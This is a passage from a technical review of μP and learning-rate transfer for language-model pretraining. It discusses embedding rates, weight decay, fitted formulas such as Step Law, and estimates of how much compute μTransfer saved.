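Apart from its changes to number formats, u-μP also changed the learning rate for word embeddings. μP keeps this rate constant as width grows, but Blake and colleagues noticed that the best value fell. They offered no theoretical justification for their new rule, which scales the rate as 1/√n, where n is the width, but with it a model of width 2,048 matched one of width 4,096 that used the old rule.

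Hayou and Liu (2025), in *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs*, supplied a partial one about a year later. μP's theory treats the vocabulary as fixed while width goes to infinity, but a language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its width. They studied a linear network with only an embedding layer and an output layer, after one step of a simplified version of Adam. Updating a token's embedding changes the network's output by an amount proportional to

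√(n + 2n(n − 1)/(πV))

where V is the size of the vocabulary. If V stays fixed as n grows, the part with n² takes over and the effect grows like n, as μP assumes. If V is much larger than n, the effect grows only like √n. With a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 32,768, the n² part is only about 4 per cent as large as the other. The reason is that an embedding's gradient combines signals from every word in the vocabulary, so the update lines up only weakly with the output weights for any one word.

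From this, Hayou and Liu concluded that the embedding learning rate should be about √n times the hidden one, whereas μP makes the ratio grow in proportion to n. Their experiments on small models agreed with this on average, but the results varied a lot. They also trained two models with a billion parameters on 1.75 trillion tokens each. One used the same learning rate everywhere, which they describe as the conventional choice, and the other used an embedding rate about 45 times higher. The second model learned faster throughout and finished with a lower loss. Raising the ratio further brought slight additional gains, so the experiment supports a much higher embedding learning rate but doesn't show that √n is better than μP's rule.

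Kalra and Barkeshli measured how much the embeddings matter compared with the rest of μP. They started from a version of SP in which every learning rate shrinks like 1/n. This version differs from μP in the embedding learning rate, the learning rate of the normalization layers, the initial size of the output weights, and the divisor for attention scores. They tested all 16 combinations of these four differences at widths from 128 to 2,048, in models with up to about a billion parameters.

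Changing only the embedding learning rate made SP match μP, and giving μP the lower embedding learning rate of SP made it unstable. The initial output weights hardly mattered. Changing only the attention divisor, in either SP or μP, made the final loss more sensitive to small errors in the copied learning rate.

The SP baseline already used μP's 1/n rule for the hidden layers, so this result doesn't prove that μP is mostly unnecessary. Once the hidden layers scale correctly, the embeddings account for most of the remaining difference. This agrees with Yang and Hu's 2020 classification, in which SP with this learning rate limits the input layer more than any other.

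Slow embeddings also made training unstable, which the theory had not predicted. Kalra and Barkeshli confirmed this by switching the embedding learning rate partway through training. Raising it early in an SP run removed the instability, while lowering it in a μP run left a gap in the loss that never fully closed. They ran each configuration with only one random seed. They tested only two rules for the embedding rate, constant and 1/n, so their results do not show whether 1/√n is better than either.

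### Weight decay

The other change that had restored transfer for Blake and colleagues was to weight decay. In AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting. When μP lowers η for a wider model, it also weakens the decay. Independent weight decay raises λ to keep ηλ the same. Several groups had found that μP transferred well only with the independent version, but the theory did not explain why.

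Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, offered an explanation that fits poorly with the theory. They tracked how much each update changes a layer's output as a fraction of that output. This fraction depends on the size of the update relative to the weights and on the alignment ratio, which is how well the update lines up with the layer's inputs compared with how well the weights do. μP assumes that the alignment ratio grows like √n, because updates match the inputs closely while random weights do not. Relative updates should then shrink like 1/√n.

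In Llama-style models, the assumption held only briefly before the alignment ratio fell to about 1 at every width. After that, wide and narrow models needed relative updates of the same size, but μP's scaling made the wide models' updates too small.

Independent weight decay keeps relative weight updates from shrinking as models get wider. Suppose a typical weight has size w and each step moves it by about the learning rate, η, in a fairly random direction. Each step adds about η² to w², and decay with coefficient λ removes about 2ηλw². These balance when w² is proportional to η/λ, so the relative update, η/w, is proportional to √(ηλ). Under μP, a model 16 times as wide has η divided by 16. Ordinary weight decay leaves λ unchanged, so the wide model's relative updates eventually become a quarter as large as the narrow model's. Independent weight decay keeps ηλ constant, so they end up the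 same size.

The alignment ratio falls because batches are large. Each update averages the gradients from many tokens. The part that comes from a given token lines up perfectly with that token's input, while the parts from other tokens act more like noise. If the tokens were unrelated, the noise would be larger than the aligned part by a factor of about √(B/n), where B is the number of tokens in a batch and n is the width. Kosson and colleagues used batches of about a million tokens, so at a width of 2,048 this factor is about 23. Early in training, the gradients from different tokens are similar and reinforce one another, which is why μP's assumption holds at first. The problem never arises in the infinite-width limit because n is always much larger than B.

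On this account, μP with independent weight decay acts as an extra warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start of training. At 16 times the width, relative updates start 16 times smaller than they would without μP's scaling and gradually catch up. Kosson and colleagues tested this by dropping μP's scaling and adding warmup directly. Lengthening the usual linear warmup from 10 to 50 per cent of training did not help much. An exponential warmup could give good transfer, but it needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates.

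These experiments trained models of up to a billion parameters on up to 20 billion tokens, using a simplified μP without the special rules for attention and the output layer. Other groups have reached similar conclusions. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites three works for the claim that μTransfer helps mainly early in training unless developers adjust weight decay.

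Weight decay is probably only part of the explanation, however. Kalra and Barkeshli got reliable transfer without any weight decay when the embeddings learned quickly enough, and adding weight decay did not fix their least stable set-ups. They also found that keeping ηλ constant works less well when larger models train on proportionally more data, as they usually do. Making ηλ shrink like 1/n² reduced the drift in the best learning rate but caused other problems, and they left the choice of rule as an open question.

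### Longer training

The best learning rate also falls as training gets longer, which matters because proxy models usually train on far fewer tokens than their targets. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, used a cube-root rule from earlier research:

η(T) = η(T₀) × (T/T₀)^(−1/3)

where T₀ is the length of the proxy's training and T is the length of the target's. Ten times as many steps call for a learning rate about 2.2 times lower. In the GPT-3 experiment of 2022, where the target trained on nearly nineteen times as many tokens as even the longer proxy trials, this rule would have lowered the copied learning rate by a factor of about 2.7. The μTransfer team did not lower it. That may have cost them some performance, but Apte used the rule on different models with a different optimizer, so it may not apply to theirs.

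Apte tested a new form of weight decay, which fades as the learning rate falls during training, on models from 73 million to 932 million parameters. He combined the cube-root rule with μP to choose the learning rates without tuning each model. At the largest size, the model trained with the new weight decay reached the same loss in about 30 per cent fewer steps. This is a larger saving than CompleteP's at the best model shape, and it came from changing a few lines of code unrelated to μP. μP reduced the tuning needed to make the comparison. Such indirect savings are hard to count but may be common, since any team that tests ideas on several sizes of model has to choose a learning rate for each.

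### New architectures and optimizers

*Tensor Programs V* tested μP on designs that were already becoming dated by 2023, and the old rules may not apply to newer components. Researchers have published a version of μP adapted for mixture-of-experts models, and Apte used it for the experiments above.

Grouped-query attention needed a new derivation. In this design, several query vectors share one key and one value vector, which saves memory when the model runs. The sharing amounts to repeating weights, and a matrix with repeated parts stretches vectors differently from a random matrix of the same size. Chickering and colleagues changed their measure of stretch to allow for this and showed that the best learning rate transferred between models with different amounts of sharing.

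The opposite happened with hybrid models, which mix transformer blocks with state-space blocks. A state-space block summarises the text so far in a memory of fixed size, so it handles long texts cheaply. Theorists had shown in 2024 that some of its operations fall outside Tensor Programs, and they had derived special rules for it. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, compared these rules with plain μP on seven architectures:

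| Scheme | Architectures in which the best learning rate moved between widths 256 and 1,024 |
|---|---|
| Plain μP | 0 of 7 |
| μP with the special state-space rules | 6 of 7 |
| SP | 7 of 7 |

Plain μP succeeded even though every scheme failed the coordinate check, the standard test of a correct μP implementation. Seo and colleagues think Adam compensates by rescaling the gradient for each weight, which balances components that the theory would treat separately. They also point out that the special rules assume a memory that grows with the model, whereas in practice its size is fixed.

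The learning rates in the table were about a factor of three apart, so the table would not show smaller shifts. The runs were also short and made about seven passes over a small dataset, a kind of set-up that Blake and colleagues had found too favourable to μP. But plain μP also passed in longer runs at 1.24 billion parameters and on Nemotron-H, a hybrid design that Nvidia uses in production.

Muon, an optimizer that many developers of open models have adopted since 2025, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients and adjusts the result so that the update stretches vectors by about the same amount in every direction. For a square matrix, the stretch of each update then equals the learning rate at any width, as the spectral version of μP requires. A popular variant multiplies the update by roughly √n, which loses this property but lets developers reuse learning rates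 from AdamW.

Zheng and colleagues used their condition to derive rules for nine optimizers, including AdamW and two versions of Muon. Kosson and colleagues suggest that Muon may avoid the alignment problem, because its updates may line up with the inputs to the same small extent throughout training. If so, part of what μP does for Adam would be built into Muon.

### How much of this was theory?

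| Problem | Repair | Where the repair came from |
|---|---|---|
| Settings drift with depth | Residual multiplier of 1/L | Theory, against the advice of *Tensor Programs VI* |
| Training fails in low precision | Unit scaling | Theory for the start of training, measurement for the rest |
| Embedding rate drifts with width | Shrink it like 1/√n | Trial, with a partial theory a year later |
| Transfer fades during training | Independent weight decay | Trial, explained later |
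| Best rate falls in longer training | Cube-root rule | Trial |
| Grouped-query attention | New measure of stretch | Theory |
| Hybrid models | None needed with Adam | Trial, where theory predicted trouble |

Theory worked best for changes to a network's shape, where the right power of n or L can be found by counting the terms that add up and checking whether they reinforce one another. It worked less well for anything that depends on how a long training run unfolds. Its predictions that transfer was impossible were unreliable, since transfer across depth and transfer in hybrid models both turned out to be possible.

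The original explanation of transfer was that wide μP networks all approximate the same infinitely wide network, so they share the same best learning rate. In its simple form, this explanation no longer seems right for language models, because measurements by Kosson and colleagues contradict one of its main assumptions for most of a typical training run. μP's underlying aim, to make features change at the same rate at every width, has held up better. Independent weight decay seems to help because it achieves that aim when μP's own scaling no longer does.

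Developers might have found much of μP's practical benefit by trial and error, as OpenAI's learning rates for GPT-3 suggest. The need for faster learning in the embeddings is a stronger case for the theory. Yang and Hu identified this problem in 2020, but the conventional recipe that Hayou and Liu used as their baseline in 2025 still gave embeddings the same learning rate as the rest of the network.

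Researchers have also made some progress in explaining why the best learning rate settles at smaller widths than the loss does. Kalra and Barkeshli describe both with power laws, in which the loss at width n approaches its limit like n^(−α) and the best learning rate approaches its own limit like n^(−β). Near the optimum, the extra loss from a slightly wrong learning rate is proportional to the square of the error, so it shrinks like n^(−2β). If 2β is larger than α, this extra loss shrinks faster than the benefit of extra width, and copying the learning rate from a small model becomes safer with scale. After also allowing for changes in how sharply the loss curves around its optimum, they found that μP meets this condition comfortably. So does their version of SP, although its instability makes the best learning rate harder to find. They fitted these exponents to finished training runs rather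 than deriving them. Soufiane Hayou has proved that learning rates transfer under μP in linear multilayer perceptrons, which are far simpler than any transformer.

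## 2024–2026: other ways to set the learning rate

How much μP added to AI capabilities depends on what developers would have done without it. The obvious alternatives were to copy an older model's settings, or to measure how the best learning rate changes across small models and extrapolate. By 2026 researchers had also found ways to make settings transfer without μP's initialization, or without its learning-rate rule for width.

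### Fitting a formula to small runs

A developer who takes this route trains models of several small sizes on several amounts of text, sweeps the learning rate for each combination and records the best value. The results usually fit a power law fairly well:

η = c × N^α × D^β

Here η is the best learning rate, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Taking logarithms gives log η = log c + α log N + β log D, so the developer can fit c, α and β by ordinary linear regression, then put in the target model's N and D to predict its best learning rate. The network keeps its standard parametrization (SP), and the formula accounts for training length, which μP's theory leaves out.

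The idea is slightly older than μP. OpenAI's January 2020 study of scaling laws included a formula for the learning rate, which Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) give in *Predictable Scale* as η = 0.003239 − 0.0001395 × log N. If the logarithm is natural, the formula gives a learning rate of zero at about 12 billion parameters and a negative rate for the largest GPT-3, so OpenAI must have chosen that model's rate some other way.

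In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek fitted power laws for its DeepSeek LLM and tested them on models with 7 and 67 billion parameters. Its formulas depend only on training compute, C:

η = 0.3188 × C^(−0.125)  and  B = 0.292 × C^0.3271

where B is the batch size in tokens. As Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, point out, this hides a possible difference between a small model trained on a lot of text and a large model trained on a little.

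Li and colleagues, at the Chinese company StepFun, separated the two. They trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total, using nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Their formula, Step Law, comes from 1,912 of these runs, with models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters and 2 to 100 billion tokens:

η = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307  and  B = 0.58 × D^0.571

The learning rate should be about five times lower for a model with ten times as many parameters. If the model is trained on ten times as much text, the learning rate should double and the batch size should nearly quadruple.

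To test the formula, Li and colleagues held back the combination of a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and trained 120 models to find its true optimum. Step Law's settings gave a loss within 0.1 per cent of the best, while the settings from DeepSeek's and OpenAI's formulas each gave a loss a little over 0.9 per cent above it. The test favoured Step Law because every run ended at the same very low learning rate. Most earlier developers had let the rate decay to a tenth of its peak, which Li and colleagues found makes a lower peak look best.

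### GPT-3 by formula

We can apply these formulas to the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens. For Step Law, N^(−0.713) is about 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ and D^0.307 is about 3,340. The learning rate is 1.79 times their product, or about 5.9 × 10⁻⁴. For DeepSeek's formula, C is 6 × N × D, or about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs.

| Source of the settings | Learning rate (×10⁻⁴) | Batch size (tokens) |
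|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 1.2 | 2M |
| μTransfer, 2022 (hidden weights) | 3.8 | – |
| DeepSeek's formula, 2024 | 5.5 | 4.9M |
| Step Law, 2025 | 5.9 | 2.1M |

All three later methods give a learning rate three to five times higher than the one OpenAI used. The calculation ignores differences in architecture and data, and it extrapolates Step Law to a model almost seven times larger than any used to fit it. Still, it suggests that a good fitted formula would have given OpenAI much the same correction as μTransfer did.

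However, few developers at the time had enough compute for a study like Step Law. Step Law took about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs if its chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed. That is under 0.3 per cent of the compute used to train Grok 4, but more than four times the compute used to train the largest GPT-3 model.

### Where the formulas fail

A formula fitted to one training recipe may not suit another. Step Law raises the learning rate for longer training, whereas the cube-root rule that Apte used lowers it. This is partly because Step Law also enlarges the batch, and larger batches allow higher learning rates. If the best rate grows with the square root of the batch size, the larger batch would offset most of the decrease under the cube-root rule, but not enough to produce an increase.

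Romanyukov and colleagues tried Step Law on much smaller models, with about 250,000 to 2 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. A power law still fitted well, but Step Law's own constants gave learning rates 2.4 to 6.6 times too high. The data, vocabulary and schedule also differed from StepFun's, so model size may not be the only cause of the mismatch.

In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with 22 to 707 million parameters and found that the best learning rate at large scale was higher than a power law fitted to the smaller runs predicted. They also calculated how much extra training a model would need to make up for using the predicted rate. The table gives their results for the largest model at 100 billion tokens.

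| Compute for the smaller sweeps, as a share of a full-size sweep | Extra training, fitted across model sizes | Extra training, fitted across training lengths | Extra training, fitted across lengths with the effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | – | 17.0% | 1.2% |
| 21% | 7.9% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The effective learning rate in the last column is how far each step turns the direction of a weight matrix. Normalization layers cancel most of the effect of a matrix's size, so its direction matters more. AdamW takes roughly 1/(2ηλ) steps to bring the weights to a stable size, where λ is the weight decay. At the lowest learning rate in their example, this is about 330,000 steps, which is longer than many training runs. The effective rate is proportional to η before the weights settle and to √η afterwards, so a fit made in one phase is inaccurate in the other.

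These searches also take a lot of compute. The team tried nine or ten learning rates, so a fifth of a full-size sweep uses about as much compute as two full training runs. A frontier developer would have to extrapolate from far smaller models, and the table suggests that errors grow as the search budget shrinks.

*Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kakao, a South Korean internet company, combined the two approaches to avoid some of this computation when it chose the learning rate for a mixture-of-experts model with 155 billion parameters. Kakao used μP to transfer the rate across model widths and a fitted power law to extend it from about 500 billion training tokens to 10 trillion. The five proxy runs took about 1 per cent of the compute of the final run, which had no spikes in its loss. Testing other rates at full scale would have taken too much compute,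 so it is not known whether a different rate would have been better.

Kim and colleagues estimate that fitting the effect of model size as well would have taken another 2.4 × 10²³ FLOPs, nearly four times the compute of their actual search but only about 4 per cent of that of the final run. For Kakao, the advantage of μP over a fitted formula was roughly this saving in compute, provided the formula would have found an equally good learning rate.

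### Standard initialization with better learning rates

Other researchers asked whether developers needed μP's initialization. Everett, Xiao and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained tens of thousands of transformers of up to 26.8 billion parameters for *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024). They combined four parametrizations with three kinds of optimizer at 14 widths, from 128 to 16,384.

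μP makes the initial output weights proportional to 1/n, where n is the width, instead of SP's 1/√n. This is necessary only if learned changes in the features line up with those starting weights, which Yang and Hu assumed at the output layer but not at earlier ones. Everett and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that, without it, SP could learn features at any width if each layer had a suitable learning rate.

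For Adam, they kept the embedding learning rate constant and made the hidden and output rates proportional to 1/n. They also tuned a separate multiplier for each type of layer at width 1,024 and reused these multipliers at other widths. The table gives the loss of the largest models, each with its best overall learning rate.

| Parametrization | One learning rate for all layers | Per-layer scaling | Per-layer scaling and tuned multipliers |
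|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 2.625 | 2.576 | 2.572 |
| Neural tangent | 2.592 | 2.615 | 2.591 |
| μP | 2.727 | 2.646 | 2.599 |

With the full treatment, the best overall learning rate barely depended on width in any of these three. According to the fitted trends, it fell by about a fifth under SP and a quarter under μP as width grew 128-fold. SP also had the lowest loss. A 15.3-billion-parameter SP model beat the 26.8-billion-parameter μP model.

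Everett and colleagues argued that the GPT-3 experiment in *Tensor Programs V* was unfair to SP because the μP model had per-layer learning rates and tuned multipliers, while the SP model had neither. These settings changed the outcome in their own experiments, where μP with both (2.599) beat SP with neither (2.625) but lost to SP with both.

SP's lead may not carry over to normal training. Each model trained on about 6.6 billion tokens, so the largest had only a quarter of a token per parameter, compared with the 20 that Cerebras used. When Kalra and Barkeshli trained models with 20 tokens per parameter in 2026, the fitted limiting loss was nearly the same for most parametrizations.

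The best-performing version of SP uses a constant learning rate for embeddings and a rate proportional to 1/n for everything else, the same rules that *Tensor Programs V* had prescribed for Adam under μP. Everett and colleagues therefore showed that one part of μP was unnecessary, and gave strong evidence that its learning-rate rules work well.

### A direct comparison

In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory compared μTransfer with a fitted formula, using mixture-of-experts models based on Alibaba's Qwen3. The team fitted the formula by training models of four sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, at six or seven learning rates each. For μTransfer, it tuned the learning rate and initial weight size on proxies with 2 billion parameters, then applied published rules for width, depth, weight decay and training length.

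The team used each method to train models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The formula did better at both sizes on MMLU and CMMLU, multiple-choice tests of knowledge in English and Chinese. The team then trained the 4-billion-parameter models on another 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text while lowering the learning rate. The final scores were:

| Test | μTransfer | Fitted formula |
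|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.23% | 43.51% |
| CMMLU | 40.58% | 42.81% |

This is evidence against μTransfer as a complete recipe, but only weak evidence about μP's rule for width. The targets were only 1.5 and 2 times as wide as their proxies, so the rule changed the hidden learning rate by at most a factor of two. The rule for training length changed it by a factor of about 1.6. Any of the borrowed rules, or the search on the proxies, could have caused the weaker results.

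Fitting the formula took slightly more compute than training the 12-billion-parameter target once, counting only the parameters that each token uses. A developer would have to reuse the formula for larger models to recover that compute.

The team also tested the idea behind per-layer rates by searching for the best learning rate for each of the embeddings, hidden weights, output layer and router (the part that assigns tokens to experts). Using these instead of a single rate changed the loss by at most 0.01 in the middle and late stages of training, which the team considered negligible. A change of that size may still matter, since a difference of 0.016 corresponded to about 12 per cent of compute in the CompleteP experiments.

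The likely reason for the small effect is QK-norm, a newer component that rescales the query and key vectors before attention compares them. *Tensor Programs V* had warned that attention scores would blow up with width under SP. The team's scores blew up only when the team left QK-norm out of the calculation, so QK-norm had solved one of the problems that μP was meant to solve. But these models were at most 1,280 units wide, and Everett and colleagues found large benefits from per-layer scaling in models more than ten times wider and without QK-norm.

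### Holding the weights at a fixed size

A third approach changes the optimizer. Everett and colleagues also tested a version of Adam that scales each update by the size of the weights it changes. With one learning rate for all layers and no tuned multipliers, their largest models reached losses of 2.570 to 2.580 under SP, μP and the neural tangent parametrization, about as good as the best result with ordinary Adam.

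Hypersphere optimization takes this further by fixing the size of the weights too. After each step, the optimizer rescales every weight matrix W to its original size:

W(new) = C × (W − ηG) / ‖W − ηG‖

where G is the update, C is the original size and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. All matrices of size C lie on the surface of a sphere in many dimensions, which gives the method its name. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) presents HyperP, a set of transfer rules for this method, mainly with the Muon optimizer. HyperP gives G the same size as W, so a learning rate of 0.01 changes each matrix by about 1 per cent of its size per step.

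Muon's updates stretch vectors about equally in every direction, so fixing the sizes in this way also keeps the stretch independent of width. Hidden layers therefore need no separate rule for adjusting the learning rate with width. Weight decay also has almost no effect, because rescaling undoes the shrinkage it causes.

HyperP still needs a rule for depth and uses the one from Depth-μP. For training length D, it uses a fitted power law in which the best learning rate is proportional to D^(−0.32), very close to the cube-root rule.

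The researchers tuned one learning rate on a model with 208 million parameters, then used HyperP to scale up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At that size, a Muon baseline using μP++, an extension of μP that covers depth, would have needed 1.58 times as much compute to reach the same loss. HyperP's advantage grew with scale. The gain is larger than most reported for μP itself, but it combines the effects of a different optimizer and different transfer rules. μP++ has no rule for training length, so the baseline may have fallen behind partly because its learning rate became too high in longer runs.

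### Could developers have done without μP?

Fitted formulas are the best evidence that developers could set learning rates without μP. OpenAI had one before μP existed, and DeepSeek built competitive models with its own. These formulas require no theory of infinitely wide networks, and a developer with a modest budget can fit one to a few dozen small runs, with some loss of accuracy.

The other rival methods draw much more on μP. Everett and colleagues generalized Yang and Hu's classification of parametrizations and arrived at the same learning-rate exponents for Adam. HyperP takes its depth rule from *Tensor Programs VI*, and its width argument follows the spectral version of μP. Without the original theory, these methods would probably have come later or looked different, so it would be a mistake to count them as alternatives to μP that developers could have used.

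Formulas and parametrizations overlap. Kalra and Barkeshli note that a fitted law for the best learning rate can be built into the parametrization, after which the best setting stays roughly constant with scale. Trial and error could have led to a rule much like μP's in this way. The theory's advantage was that it supplied the exponents for each type of layer in advance, whereas finding them by experiment would have taken many sweeps.

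μP was therefore probably most valuable in its first few years. The full version of *Tensor Programs V* appeared in March 2022 and DeepSeek published its formulas in January 2024, less than two years later. Large companies may have been fitting similar formulas privately for some time before that.

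## How much compute the method saved

Published claims about μTransfer's savings range from a few per cent to more than a hundredfold, mainly because they compare different things. A search on the proxy model takes far less compute than the same search on the target, but that is a saving only if somebody would have run the larger search. A developer who would otherwise have copied older settings saves nothing on tuning, and gains only if the new settings produce a better model.

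One formula covers all of these cases, if every cost is a multiple of the compute used for the final training run:

gain = g × (1 + k) / (1 + p)

Here p is the compute used by the proxy search, k is the compute the developer would have used for tuning without μTransfer, and g is the benefit of better settings. If g is 1.2, the old settings would have needed 20 per cent more training compute to reach the same loss. An overall gain of 1 means that μTransfer made no difference, and anything below 1 means that the search used more compute than it saved.

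### The 7 per cent

*Tensor Programs V* estimates the cost of the GPT-3 search by multiplying parameters by training tokens, for the proxy trials and then for the target:

p = 40M × (350 × 4B + 117 × 16B) / (6.7B × 300B) ≈ 0.065

The paper rounds this up to 7 per cent. The estimate counts the 101 diverged trials as full runs; if the team had stopped each of them immediately, p would have been 4.8 per cent. The estimate also leaves out attention's token-to-token comparisons, which take up a larger share of the compute in a narrow model. Including them would raise p to perhaps 8 or 10 per cent, assuming the proxy used GPT-3's sequences of 2,048 tokens.

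Running the same 467 trials on the full-size model would have taken 3.27 trillion tokens, 10.9 times as many as the final run, and 168 times as much compute as the proxy search. With k = 10.9 and g = 1, the gain is about 11.

But nobody would have run that search. *Tensor Programs V* itself calls tuning at this scale "not feasible at all" without μTransfer, which means there was no tuning compute to save. OpenAI had chosen its 2020 settings without such a search, so k was close to zero. Compared with that practice, μTransfer added about 6.5 per cent to the compute used for the model, and all of its benefit had to come from g.

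### BERT, where the search cost as much as the model

The target model in the BERT experiment was much smaller, so the search used more compute relative to the target's training run. Each of the 256 trials used 1/220 of the compute of a full BERT-large run, so together they used as much as 1.16 such runs. μP accounts for only part of that 220-fold reduction. A factor of 10 comes from shorter trials, which a developer can also run under standard parametrization (SP).

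The search also supplied the settings for BERT-base, which takes about 18 per cent as much compute as BERT-large. Training both models once with the published settings would have used as much compute as 1.18 BERT-large runs, so the search nearly doubled the total compute.

The results for the two models give a rough estimate of how much compute the better settings saved. With the published settings, going from BERT-base to BERT-large took 5.5 times the compute and lowered the loss from 1.995 to 1.731. μTransfer lowered BERT-large's loss further, to 1.683. On a power law through the two published points, reaching that loss with the published settings would take about 40 per cent more compute, and matching μTransfer's smaller improvement to BERT-base would take about 16 per cent more. Averaged over the two models and weighted by compute, g is roughly 1.4. Since p is 0.98, the gain is about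 0.7, so for these two models alone the search used more compute than it saved.

A curve fitted to two points is unreliable, but g would have to be about 2 for the search to break even. The search makes more sense if the developer reuses the settings for other models in the family, or if many people will use the finished model, since a better model of the same size takes no more compute to run.

### The search shrinks beside larger runs

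The proxy can stay the same size while the target grows, so the search uses a smaller fraction of the compute needed for a larger run. The GPT-3 search took about 7.9 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which the table compares with larger runs.

| Final run | Compute (FLOPs) | GPT-3 search as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 6.7B | 1.2 × 10²² | 6.5% |
| GPT-3, 175B | 3.2 × 10²³ | 0.25% |
| A run of 10²⁵ FLOPs | 10²⁵ | 0.008% |
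| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.00016% |

In practice, searches for large models take more compute than this. Very narrow proxy models can give misleading results, and trials on 4 billion tokens are a poor guide to a run on 10 trillion. A proxy may also need enough layers, or enough experts, to behave like the target model. Kakao's search for its 155-billion-parameter model took about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, nearly 80 times as much as the GPT-3 search.

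A bigger search is also worthwhile when the final run uses a lot of compute. If more careful tuning were worth 1 per cent of Grok 4's training compute, a developer could use up to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs on it without a net loss of compute. That is more than 6,000 times the compute used in the GPT-3 search.

The relative compute needed for rival methods falls in the same way. Kakao could have fitted a formula for the effect of model size instead of using μP, which would have taken extra compute equal to about 4 per cent of its final run. k is then about 0.05 and p about 0.01. If both methods had found equally good settings, the gain was about 1.04. This is probably the most realistic figure available for the tuning compute that μP saves a large developer today, and it is far below 168.

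### What a lower loss is worth

For most developers, then, the important number is g. The best public data for estimating it come from Cerebras-GPT, because Dey and colleagues published a formula that relates loss to training compute f:

L(f) = (f / 5.984 × 10²²)^(−0.0737) + 0.5066

The conversion starts by subtracting the constant 0.5066, the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove. At 590 million parameters, the SP model's loss of 2.181 becomes 1.6744 and the μP model's 2.155 becomes 1.6484, a ratio of 1.0158. The curve is so flat that even this small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. Raising the ratio to the power 1/0.0737, or about 13.6, gives 1.24, so the SP recipe would have needed 24 per cent more compute to match the μP model.

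| Size | Change in loss under μP | Equivalent change in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 111M | −0.8% | +14% |
| 256M | +0.4% | −7% |
| 590M | −1.2% | +24% |
| 1.3B | −0.7% | +13% |
| 2.7B | +0.7% | −11% |

The average compute gain is about 5.5 per cent. Cerebras's headline figure, a loss 0.43 per cent below the trend for the SP models, is equivalent to a gain of from 7.5 per cent at the smallest size to 8.4 per cent at the largest. The proxy search used about 2 per cent as much compute as the five μP models together, which leaves a net gain of 3 to 6 per cent.

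This is hard to distinguish from chance. The random variation of 0.35 per cent between Cerebras's training runs corresponds to a 6 or 7 per cent difference in compute. If every model varied by that much, the average difference across five pairs would have a standard error of 0.22 per cent. The measured average was 0.31 per cent, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. Comparing the μP models with the trend doesn't help much, because the seven SP models are too scattered to determine the trend precisely.

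The GPT-3 experiment suggests a much larger g. Cerebras's formula describes different text, so it converts loss to compute only roughly, but it equates the fall in loss from 2.03 to 1.98 with about 57 per cent more compute. Accounting for the compute used in the search reduces g to about 1.5. If the tuned model matched one with 13 billion parameters, as claimed, g would be almost 2. Both figures also include the effects of the other differences between the models, so they are closer to upper limits than to estimates.

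### Savings that other users report

*Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP*, by researchers at ByteDance and several universities, reports how much compute it took to tune image generators. For PixArt-α, which has 610 million parameters, a hyperparameter search on a 40-million-parameter proxy took 5.5 per cent of the compute of one full training run. For an 18-billion-parameter model, the search took 3 per cent of the compute that human experts typically use for tuning.

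The second figure is unusual because it compares μTransfer with what people actually do. The saving it implies depends heavily on how much compute experts normally use for tuning. If they use as much as on the final run, cutting that to 3 per cent reduces total compute by a factor of 1.9. If they use a tenth as much, the factor is only 1.1. The comparison also relies on a typical figure for tuning compute, rather than one from a rival team tuning the same model.

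The same paper reports the largest g for any μP model. The image generator DiT-XL-2 originally trained for 7 million steps, and the μP version reached slightly better image quality after 2.4 million, which makes g about 2.9. However, the original's published settings used a learning rate of 0.0001 throughout, while the μP version's learning rate was about 2.4 times as high for hidden weights and nearly ten times as high for input weights. This comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the speed-up the original design could have had from a higher learning rate alone.

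Chickering writes that a correct implementation of μP "could save millions of dollars in compute" on a large run. If a run the size of Grok 4's costs $700 million, as assumed earlier, a 1 per cent saving would be $7 million. The claim could therefore be true even if μP's benefit were too small to show up in an experiment like Cerebras's.

Microsoft's estimate of a tenfold gain in efficiency applies only to tuning. A team that would have used the compute of five full training runs on tuning could use half a run's worth instead, and its total, including the final run, would fall from 6 runs to 1.5. The saving would be at most 5 per cent of the total for a team that would have used only a twentieth of a run on tuning.

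### Compared with other progress in algorithms

Researchers measure progress in AI software by how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls. Estimates vary widely:

- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the requirement halved every 8.4 months, equivalent to a 2.7-fold improvement a year. The 95 per cent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months.
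- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of ten times a year once training after pretraining is included, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

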